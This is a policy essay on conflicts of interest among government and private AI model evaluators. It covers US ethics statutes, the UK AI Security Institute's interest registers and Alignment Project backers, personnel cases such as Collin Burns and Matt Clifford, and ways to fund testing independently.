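When an evaluator declares that she owns shares in an AI developer or teaches at a foreign university, her agency has to decide whether to give the test to a colleague, make her sell the shares, let her take part anyway or end her employment. If she holds an office covered by the Foreign Emoluments Clause, however, only Congress can let her keep a salary from a foreign state.

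These safeguards work best against conflicts of interest created by shares, which an evaluator can value and sell. They are less effective when an evaluator hopes for a future job, and least effective against leaks to a foreign employer.

### Shares and the criminal law

Under Section 208, the conflict-of-interest statute in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an evaluator may not work on a matter if she knows that her spouse, her minor child, her business partner or a company with which she is negotiating for a job has a financial interest in it. The statute can also treat the interests of a secondee's home employer as the secondee's own.

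The statute counts giving advice, making recommendations and investigating as taking part. It therefore covers an evaluator who only tests models and reports what she finds, even though the Foreign Emoluments Clause may not apply to her because she lacks legal power. It also explicitly covers special government employees.

There must be a close causal link between the government matter and the financial interest, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an older summary on the federal ethics office's website. The American testing centre's reports could have such a link to a developer's profits, even though nobody has to act on them. For example, a report that an unreleased model can break into banks' networks could delay its launch and cost the developer months of sales. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer and works on the report, arguing that there is no link because the report isn't binding,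 may have committed a crime if that argument is wrong.

Small shareholdings are exempt. The Office of Government Ethics' *67 FR 12443* (2002) raised the limit for matters such as the test of one company's product from $5,000 to $15,000. The shares must be publicly traded, and the limit applies to the combined holdings of the evaluator, her spouse and her minor children. She could test a Google model while owning $10,000 of shares in Google's parent company, but she could not test an unlisted start-up's model while owning $10,000 of its shares.

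The Office of Government Ethics generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as one that also affects its parent company. An evaluator with $20,000 of shares in SpaceX, the parent of xAI, should therefore not test an xAI model without a waiver.

A deliberate violation can bring up to five years in prison, but prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a data project at Syracuse University, reports two in the 2026 fiscal year on its page *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. The low number could mean that employees obey the law or that violations go undetected.

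### Former employers, relatives and friends

An evaluator can have a reason to favour a developer without owning any of it. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) sets out the impartiality rule for these cases. The rule applies when someone with whom she has a "covered relationship" is a party to the matter or represents one. Covered relationships include those with:

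- anyone with whom she has, or wants, a business relationship beyond ordinary shopping
- members of her household and close relatives
- the employers of her spouse, parents and children
- anyone she has worked for in the past year
- organisations in which she plays an active part

She then has to ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, leaving aside her reputation for honesty. If so, she must stay out of the matter unless her agency authorises her to take part.

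Two of the rule's examples involve employees who test products for the Defense Department. One tests aircraft electronics, and his adult child takes a job in the manufacturer's human resources division. He can reasonably continue, because the child's work is unrelated to the electronics. Another leads the testing of a jet engine, and her lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. Friendship isn't a covered relationship, but the rule lets employees use the same process for other concerns, and she could reasonably conclude that she should step aside.

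An engineer who leaves an AI company for a government evaluator must normally stay out of tests of the company's models for a year after resigning. Once the year is over, her agency could ask her to test a model whose training methods she helped design. She would know where to look for weaknesses, but she would also be judging her own work.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has a separate rule on "extraordinary payments from former employers". If a company gives a departing employee an unusual payment of more than $10,000 because she is going into government, she must stay out of matters involving the company for two years. This could apply if an AI developer lets her keep shares she would otherwise have lost.

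The impartiality rule is poorly suited to foreign money. A foreign university that employs an evaluator every summer has a covered relationship with her, but it isn't a party to the test of an American company's model. Her manager can still give the test to someone else, but doesn't have to. A note in the rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows supervisors to withhold work over concerns about appearances that the rule doesn't cover.

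### Public and confidential forms

Senior US officials file public financial reports. The headings in Lexaris' *5 CFR Part 2634*, a copy of the disclosure rules, show that these reports cover property, income, gifts, debts, outside positions and anyone who paid the official more than $5,000 in a year. A foreign teaching post should appear in at least two of these categories.

Most people who test models are too junior to have to file a public financial disclosure report. Someone who works no more than 60 days a year generally doesn't have to file one either, whatever her rank. Many of these people instead file a confidential form with their agency's ethics office. They may be more frank because the form is private, but outsiders who doubt a test result can't check what the testers owned.

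A form also works only if the ethics official who reads it can spot a conflict. The official may not know that a company on the form has a subsidiary that trains AI models, or that a foreign university is state-owned. Annual forms can also go out of date quickly, since an evaluator can buy shares or start talking to a developer about a job the week after signing one.

### Experiments on disclosure

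Telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest can leave them worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), a study in which students guessed the value of the coins in a jar. Each guesser saw the jar only from a distance, got advice from another student who had seen it close up, and earned more for an accurate guess.

Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 if the guesser did. The guessers who knew distrusted the advice, but they didn't lower their guesses enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than those who didn't know.

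The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

Later experiments found another drawback of disclosure and one clear benefit. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

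A minister reading a test report is in the same position as the guessers in the coin experiment. If a footnote says that the lead tester owns shares in the developer, the minister still can't tell whether three successes in ten attempts should have been four or seven. An ethics official doesn't need to estimate the bias, because he can give the test to someone else before it starts. The coin experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a published declaration alone, but little evidence against declarations that lead an agency to act. The 2014 findings support publishing the declarations as well, since an evaluator who expects strangers to read hers may sell the shares first.

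### Recusal

An evaluator who recuses herself misses only one test and keeps her shares. Under the American impartiality rule, she recuses herself by not taking part. She usually doesn't have to put anything in writing, although the Office of Government Ethics calls a written notice "often prudent". Without one, her agency may be unable to show a year later that she stayed out of the test.

Recusal is harder in testing than in contracting, because an evaluator may have written the questions her team puts to every model, or the software that grades the answers. If she recuses herself only from tests of her former employer's model, she has still helped to decide what its score means. A small body may also have nobody else who can do the work.

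Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, has rules that deal with this better than a simple instruction to stay away. Its secondees declare their interests every year and may not use confidential information in their other jobs. For senior secondees, the restrictions depend on the kind of work:

| Level | Work at the council | Restriction | A possible equivalent in AI testing |
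|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broad strategy, such as how to work with business | An up-to-date declaration | Deciding how much to spend on cyber tests |
| 2 | Strategy for a field, such as support for AI research | No part in formal decisions that could benefit the secondee, their institution or their collaborators | Designing tests for all developers' models |
| 3 | Designing and awarding particular grants | No influence over work in the secondee's own area of expertise | Testing and scoring one developer's model |

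The last column is an analogy, since the council awards grants and doesn't test anything. The analogy fails at level 3, where the council can bar a chemist from judging chemistry grants because it has other people to judge them. A testing body borrows an expert on cyber attacks to run its cyber tests, so it would have to exclude her from particular developers' models rather than from her whole field.

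### Selling the shares

A sale removes the financial interest, so it suits someone who would otherwise have to recuse themselves from much of their work. A US agency can order a sale if an employee's shares would keep her from doing an important part of her job. She may then be able to defer tax on the profit by reinvesting the proceeds in government bonds or a diversified fund. Special government employees don't get this tax relief, although they are the most likely to have outside investments.

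Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the UK AI Security Institute, had to sell shares in several AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the terms in a register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He sold his holdings in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although DSIT didn't consider it within the institute's scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from a fifth company, Stability AI.

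Unusually, Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the job, however much they had risen since. This meant that he couldn't profit from anything he did or learned as chair. If a share had risen from £10 to £40 by the time of the sale, he would have received £10. But the buyer would have gained £30, and the register doesn't name the buyers.

Hogarth remains a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope and not to pass on what he learns as chair. The first promise can be checked against the firm's records, but the second is much harder to check because a remark to a colleague about which kinds of AI company have a future may go unrecorded.

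### Matt Clifford's register

Matt Clifford, who runs the investment company Entrepreneur First, joined the institute's advisory board in November 2023. In *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists his direct investments in about 40 companies, including San Francisco Compute Company and the defence technology company Helsing.

The register sets out 15 detailed conditions for a different job Clifford held, as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities from January 2025. He could make no new investments in AI, computing or digital skills, and could not change the size of his existing holdings without permission from the department's top civil servant. He had to try to sell his Faculty shares, for no more than they were worth when he signed. For ten weeks after the job ended, he had to stay out of all Entrepreneur First's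 investment decisions, unless the department released him early.

The register lists no such terms for his work with the institute. The department wrote that it did not expect his role as the institute's vice-chair to conflict with the adviser's job. That judgement covers whether the two public posts conflict, but not whether his investments could affect his advice to the institute, though his role there is advisory and gives him less power over a test than a member of staff would have.

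Clifford is an investor in Plural, Hogarth's firm, and owns shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs. These links become apparent only when the two registers are read together. They don't give either man a stake in a model test, but part of an advisory board's job is to challenge the people in charge, and shared investments could make that less comfortable.

The public saw all this late. In September 2024 someone requested Clifford's declarations under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published one on October 10, the day it replied, according to its *Response* (2024). It withheld the value of his shareholdings as personal data and said it had no count of the conflicts it had found in his earlier work on the government's AI plan. Hogarth had been chair for 16 months when the department published his register on October 18, according to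 its *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024).

These registers cover people whom ministers appoint, such as chairs and advisers. They don't cover the institute's ordinary staff, who run the tests.

### Waivers and authorisations

An evaluator who neither sells her shares nor steps aside needs a waiver. Under section 208, she must disclose the interest in full to the official responsible for her appointment. That official must then decide in writing, before she starts, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect her work.

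Special government employees who serve on federal advisory committees can get a waiver on easier terms, because the official granting it only has to certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict of interest. A part-time evaluator who tests models but doesn't sit on such a committee can't get a waiver this way, even if the centre badly needs her.

The impartiality rule also lets an agency permit an employee to work on a matter, but this permission doesn't override section 208. The agency weighs its need for the employee against the doubts a reasonable person would have. It can consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee has and how hard it would be to find someone else. In one of the rule's examples, a tax official is auditing a company that his child has just joined. He may be allowed to finish because the audit is nearly complete, nobody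 else knows the case as well and other officials will review his work.

Anyone can ask for a copy of a section 208 waiver, although the agency may black out parts of it. An authorisation under the impartiality rule may not be put in writing unless the employee asks. Outsiders therefore have little to examine when a former OpenAI employee gets permission to test an OpenAI model after three months.

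The official who grants a waiver usually also wants the work done. Few people can test advanced models, so often nobody else will be available. An agency that always accepts this as a reason for a waiver effectively has no conflict rule. It could at least require someone else without the conflict to re-grade part of the test.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU tries to deal with conflicts before it appoints anyone. Article 68 of its AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. The European Commission selects the members, who must have current expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

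Panel members may not seek or take instructions from anyone in their panel work. Each must also declare their interests publicly, so outsiders can look them up. Outsiders can't do this for most American evaluators. The AI Office must have procedures for preventing and managing conflicts.

The independence requirement covers ties to AI providers but not to foreign states. A professor paid by a Gulf ministry could therefore meet it, although she would have to declare the money and refuse the ministry's instructions. A strict reading could exclude an academic whose laboratory takes grants from a developer, and there may not be enough experts without such ties.

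### Collin Burns and the alternative of removal

The Trump administration removed Collin Burns as director of the American testing centre in April 2026. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. He had been in the job for four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

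The Commerce Department's account differs on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still going through the joining process when the department picked Chris Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction", but the department gave no reason for the change.

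Burns had a conflict of interest because he had come almost directly from Anthropic. The impartiality rule would normally have kept him out of tests of its models for a year. For a political appointee, the period might once have been two years, as in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Appearances of Bias* (2020). A director is much less useful if he can't discuss one of the most important developers. Section 208 would also have applied if he had kept Anthropic shares, but none of these reports says whether he had.

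That would have been a sound reason not to choose him, but it is a less convincing explanation for removing him within a week, since his last employer can't have been hard to discover. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its technology. The White House may have worried more about Burns's loyalty in that dispute than about the accuracy of his tests. The impartiality rule covers only accuracy, and under a note at the end of it, employees' political or moral views are no reason for recusal.

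Britain has kept the former OpenAI and Google DeepMind team leaders at its AI Security Institute, and one of them, chief technology officer Jade Leung, is now also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. By July, the American centre was looking for its next director. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, so the resignation doesn't prove that removing Burns was a mistake.

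The British approach depends on what role leaders play when the institute tests a former employer's model. The institute doesn't mention recusal in its public account of its leaders, though they may well be bound by strict terms. If it published those terms, outsiders would have less reason to suspect favouritism, and ministers could answer anyone who demanded that a leader be removed as Burns was.

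### The next job

The prospect of a job at a developer can influence an evaluator. Section 208 applies once she starts negotiating for one, so she then has to stop testing the company's models or get a waiver. Before negotiations start, she doesn't have to disclose on any form that she hopes to work there.

Foreign governments also count as prospective employers. If one offers to pay for an employee's trip to an interview, the employee must follow the law on foreign gifts as well as the ordinary rules on job-seeking, according to the version of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

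After she leaves, another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, permanently bars her from representing her new employer before the government on any specific matter, such as a contract or investigation, that she worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency or help a foreign government influence American officials for a year after leaving.

The statute mostly restricts contact with the government, so an engineer who has spent two years learning how the centre tests models can leave and immediately join a developer's safety team. She may not reveal confidential information, but she will still know which kinds of task the government finds most worrying. A longer ban on working for developers would protect the tests better, but it would also discourage laboratory staff from joining the government if they could not go back.

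### Asking Congress

Congress has consented in advance to only a few foreign benefits besides small gifts and educational scholarships. If refusing a more expensive gift would cause offence, a federal employee can accept it, but it then belongs to the United States. She can also sometimes accept travel that takes place entirely abroad. None of these exceptions covers a professor's salary.

Retired military officers have a wider exception. Under 37 U.S.C. 908, Congress consents to their working for foreign governments if the head of their military service and the Secretary of State both approve. Requiring both approvals makes sense because the Air Force, for example, can judge what a retired colonel knows about its aircraft, while the State Department can judge what the foreign government is likely to want from him. Both still depend on an honest description of the job, since neither will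 observe his work.

Congress has created no procedure for civilian evaluators who want its consent to keep a salary that counts as a foreign state's. An evaluator would need Congress to pass a measure for her, which is unrealistic for a job as small as teaching a summer course. In practice, she has to refuse the money, leave her government post or show that the Foreign Emoluments Clause doesn't apply.

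### An evaluator with shares and a summer post

Suppose a full-time engineer at the American centre owns $40,000 of shares in a listed company that is about to release an AI model. Every July, she earns $30,000 teaching at a public university in a Gulf state. She declares both, and her manager wants her to test the model in June.

| Problem | What would solve it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Her own shares in the developer | Recusal, a sale or a section 208 waiver | Telling readers of the report |
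| Shares in the developer that the university owns | Recusal, a waiver or giving up the post | Selling her own shares |
| Shares in the developer that the Gulf state owns through a fund | Her manager giving the test to a colleague | Section 208, which probably doesn't cover them |
| The salary, if it counts as the state's | Consent of Congress or refusing the money | Recusal or a waiver |
| The risk that she reveals test methods in July | Limits on what she can see, and clear confidentiality duties | A sale of shares |

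She could sell $25,000 of her shares and rely on the exemption for small holdings to keep the other $15,000. Selling all of them would be wiser, because a critic of the test would probably still see the remaining shares as a conflict of interest. A waiver would be hard to defend when she could test another company's model that month.

The salary takes longer to resolve. As a full-time federal employee, she should assume she holds a covered office, so the centre's lawyers need to find out whether the university hires its teachers independently of the state. If it does, the Clause probably lets her keep the salary, though the centre also has to check the separate ban on foreign talent programmes. If it doesn't, she may not be able to teach there even unpaid, because the Clause forbids accepting a foreign "Office" as well as pay.

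Even if the lawyers approve the post, she will arrive in the Gulf a few weeks after learning how to get past an unreleased model's safeguards. Her hosts may ask nothing improper and she may be discreet, but her manager could still reduce the risk by giving her a different test in June, or by letting her score the results without seeing the methods that broke the safeguards.

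## When the evaluating body itself takes outside money

An institutional conflict of interest arises from the funding or interests of the evaluating body rather than those of an individual employee. If one evaluator owns shares in a developer, her manager can give the test to a colleague. Reassigning the test doesn't help if the developer is paying for part of the evaluating body's work, because the colleague works for the same body.

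Safeguards for individuals tend to miss a conflict that comes from the employer's funding. An evaluator may own no shares, have no second job and truthfully leave her declaration form blank. She still knows that her employer could lose a programme if her report is harsh, and so does the director who signs it. Recusal would work only if the whole body handed the test to another, and few governments have a second body that could do it.

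### A research agency's chair joins Anthropic

In 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, took a job at Anthropic and at first meant to keep both posts. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether any conflict could be "too significant to be managed through recusal".

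Officials had learned of the job on July 31 and relied mainly on recusal. In August they agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and that ARIA's information would not reach the company. He resigned on September 6, four days after the job became public. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told the committee that Clifford would stay until November 6 for an orderly handover, on further terms, including that ARIA enter no new partnerships with Anthropic during that time.

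Recusal would have kept Clifford out of his staff's discussions about a deal with Anthropic, but the staff would still have known where their chair worked. The ban on partnerships dealt with this by restricting the whole agency. An agency can manage without one company's partnership for two months, but a testing body could not go years without dealing with a leading developer. Clifford's conflict also started with one person and could end when he left, whereas no resignation will end the conflict if a developer funds the body itself.

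### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute leads a fund called the Alignment Project, which pays for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, and the institute announced the first 60 grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

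In *The Alignment Project*, the institute currently lists 15 backers other than itself. Four are technology companies, and the institute tests models from at least two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Source of support | Backers | Sums in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | £5.6 million from OpenAI; computing credits worth up to £5 million from Amazon |
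| Canada and Australia | Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Australian AI Safety Institute | Up to $1 million from Canada |
| Other British public bodies | UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | None given |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None given |

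OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total and equals roughly 8% of the institute's own budget for one year. But the fund's grants go to universities, non-profits and companies outside the institute, and nothing in the announcements suggests that OpenAI's money pays the people who test its models.

The backers don't pool all their money. Narayan (2026), then a junior technology minister, called the project "a funding consortium" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. The institute explains in *How to apply* that backers other than the British government may issue grants on their own terms and conditions.

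Canada supports the Alignment Project, a British programme, but its money stays in Canada and gives no British evaluator a second income. The Canadian government gave $27 million to CIFAR, a research organisation, for a safety programme that CIFAR steers (CIFAR, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024). From that programme, CIFAR offered the Alignment Project up to $1 million, but only for Canadian research (Davidson, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, 2025). Four researchers at the universities of Toronto and Alberta each received $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026).

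### Who chooses the grants

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Scientists at the institute, whom it calls research sponsors, reviewed the eligible applications, and the institute shortlisted 101. The sponsors then spent several weeks helping those applicants improve their proposals.

The sponsors took no part in the final assessment, because they might have favoured the applicants they had helped. A separate panel gave recommendations and a selection board made the decisions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The institute also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

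The process is sound, but it has an important exception. The institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that each backer "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". If the panel gave two proposals equal marks, and one would look for deception in a backer's chatbot, that backer could use its own criteria to support the other proposal without publicly explaining why.

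In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI wrote that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of "already-vetted" projects that could receive grants. The dates support the company's account. Applications closed in September 2025 and the institute planned to decide by November, while OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. The company therefore had little chance to shape the first round, though it would have more in a later one.

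The backers also have links to the project's advisers, who guide its research focus. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven advisers, including a research scientist at Google DeepMind. It describes another, Zico Kolter, only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He was also on OpenAI's board when the project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. His board seat was public, and under the institute's guidance the advisers have no vote on grants, but the government's announcement does not mention his role at OpenAI, the fund's largest known corporate backer.

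### Whether the backers can influence testing

There is no public evidence that a backer has changed a test of its own model. The institute's guidance and its answers to applicants don't mention a rule separating the people who deal with backers from the people who test models. Those documents are for researchers who want grants, so the institute may have such a rule and not describe it there.

A backer could also influence the tests less directly, through the research it pays for. One of the Canadian grants went to Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, who studies how to estimate failures so rare that ordinary testing would never reveal them. If her method works, government evaluators might use it. Companies that help decide which methods to fund could therefore affect how governments test their models several years later.

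Outside funding matters less if researchers publish their methods, because others can then look for weaknesses. But the institute told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the backer and the project. Commercial investors, who may take a share of a start-up, might want more secrecy than a government does.

The institute probably depends on developers more for access than for money. Public funds could replace OpenAI's £5.6 million, but not access to its unreleased models. The grant adds to this dependence, because an official who wants both early access and another contribution has two reasons to keep the company happy.

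In February the government said a second round of the institute's grants would open in the summer. The institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason for the change, so this isn't evidence that a backer withdrew.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has disclosed even less about the funding of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts review evidence about AI and don't test models, but governments may rely on their conclusions. The panel's preliminary report in 2026 listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry.

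Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel's report left out how much each funder gave, whether it gave money or other help, and what conditions it attached. The report also contained no declarations of the members' interests. They stressed that none of this proves the funders control the panel. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea of it.

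The missing amounts matter because a list of funders doesn't show how much the panel depends on any one of them. If each of the four pays a quarter of the budget, the panel could probably survive losing one, but it could not survive losing a funder that pays 90%. Conditions on the money matter too, since a government that pays for a chapter on jobs has influenced the report even if it never sees a draft.

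The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's conflict-of-interest form in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer to publish the forms and have a committee that can order recusals.

Neither approach would solve problems of independence that have little to do with money. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so a government can soften the wording even if it has contributed no money. Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether governments have similar power over the AI panel. They also pointed out that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems but bases many of its claims on developers' test results. Even a panel whose funding created no conflicts of interest could repeat a developer's mistakes this way.

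### Sharing costs with allied governments

Governments also support each other's testing bodies directly. In May 2026 Britain and Australia signed an agreement to share information about AI risks and good testing practice, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reported that it also provides for staff exchanges. The British institute has similar agreements with other countries.

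Suppose Britain and Australia each pay £500,000 towards a joint test of a model's hacking abilities. Half the money is foreign to each government, but no tester earns more if the result pleases the other government. Ministers know about the arrangement and can end it. It would be far more worrying if Australia privately paid a British tester even £50,000, because her income would depend on Australia's goodwill and her manager might not know.

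The Foreign Emoluments Clause makes the same distinction. It restricts what people in covered offices accept, but not what one government contributes to another's project. Staff exchanges need more care than sharing project costs, because they can put an evaluator on a foreign payroll. The simplest solution is for each government to keep paying its own staff.

Governments can also control information more easily when they share it openly with each other. Two governments that exchange findings about how a model's safeguards fail can decide in advance who will see them, which they can't do if an evaluator leaks the same findings to a foreign official. The developer may still object, particularly if it has a competitor in the other country.

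Cost sharing becomes troubling when the partner has a stake in the result and the testing body can't do without its money. For example, a Gulf state might own shares in an American developer and also pay for the computers on which a European government tests that developer's models, under an agreement it can leave with a month's notice. Each tester would have an ordinary government salary and no personal conflict, but the head of the body would know that a damaging report might lead the Gulf state to withdraw. A friendly government that helps pay for testing can create the same problem if it wants its national AI company to do well.

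Joint testing can also reduce an institutional conflict of interest. If a developer supports the British institute's grants, a partner that takes nothing from the developer could repeat part of the test. If several governments' evaluators share results, a developer gains less by offering its next model only to the most lenient one.

### Private evaluators and California's new laws

Private evaluators cannot rely on a state budget. METR, which reviewed a security incident at OpenAI in 2026, takes no money from AI companies, but others sign contracts with the developers they assess. California state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

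In September 2026 California's governor signed one law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the leading companies.

Standards can keep out incompetent evaluators, but they don't by themselves change who pays. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the risk to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crash, when sellers could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggested that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

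### What each safeguard costs

A pooled fund breaks the link between a contributor and a particular test or grant, as the central fund did for factory audits in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent non-profit run their proposed fund, with a protected channel for assessors to report interference. But contributors lose control over how their money is spent, and some would give less or nothing. CIFAR, for example, offered its $1 million for Canadian research and might not have paid into a fund that could spend it all outside Canada.

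Pooling also leaves the evaluators dependent on the contributors as a group. If four AI companies supply the whole fund, no single company can punish an evaluator, but all four might prefer easier tests. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary gifts, though it would need a law and the companies would lobby over the rate.

Fixed funding terms protect a body from a contributor that threatens to withdraw its money after a bad report. A developer might promise £2 million a year for five years, with no right to stop early. It would probably promise less money on those terms, because its own finances could change. The Alignment Project gives its grant recipients less security. It normally pays them monthly, after they have done the work, and backers may end the funding if a project can't be completed. This protects public money from waste but gives a backer some leverage over researchers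 throughout the grant.

An evaluating body can easily publish the amounts and conditions of its outside funding, which lets outsiders see how much it depends on each contributor. Publication does not reduce that dependence, however, and it might drive away donors who prefer privacy.

Separating grant decisions from testing keeps the people who ask a developer for money from deciding what to write about its model. The drawback is a loss of expertise, because in a small field the best person to judge a research proposal may also be the best person to design a test. A body with 100 technical staff could separate the roles more easily than one with 20. The British institute already keeps its research sponsors off the final grant panel, so a similar rule for testing would be a modest change.

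### The case for taking the money

A testing body that refuses all outside money may be independent but lack the resources to find problems. Developers spend far more on their models than governments spend on testing them, and a body without enough staff or computing power would have to rely on the developers' own results. Its reports might then favour the industry more than those of a well-equipped body that had accepted industry money.

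Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, made a related argument when the Alignment Project began, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". OpenAI's contribution pays for roughly 12 projects at the average grant of about £450,000, and Amazon's computing credits allow experiments that few universities could afford. Refusing both would have meant less research, and the institute would still have needed the developers' permission to test their models before release.

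The argument for accepting outside money is stronger for research grants than for tests. A biased choice of grants might neglect a useful line of research, but other funders can support it. A biased test of an unreleased model may be the only test a government gets before release. The argument also depends on the public budget. Britain spends enough on its institute to pay for all the testing itself and use outside money only for grants. The much smaller American centre has a better case for accepting help with computing, but a single contribution as large as OpenAI's would equal at least half its annual budget.
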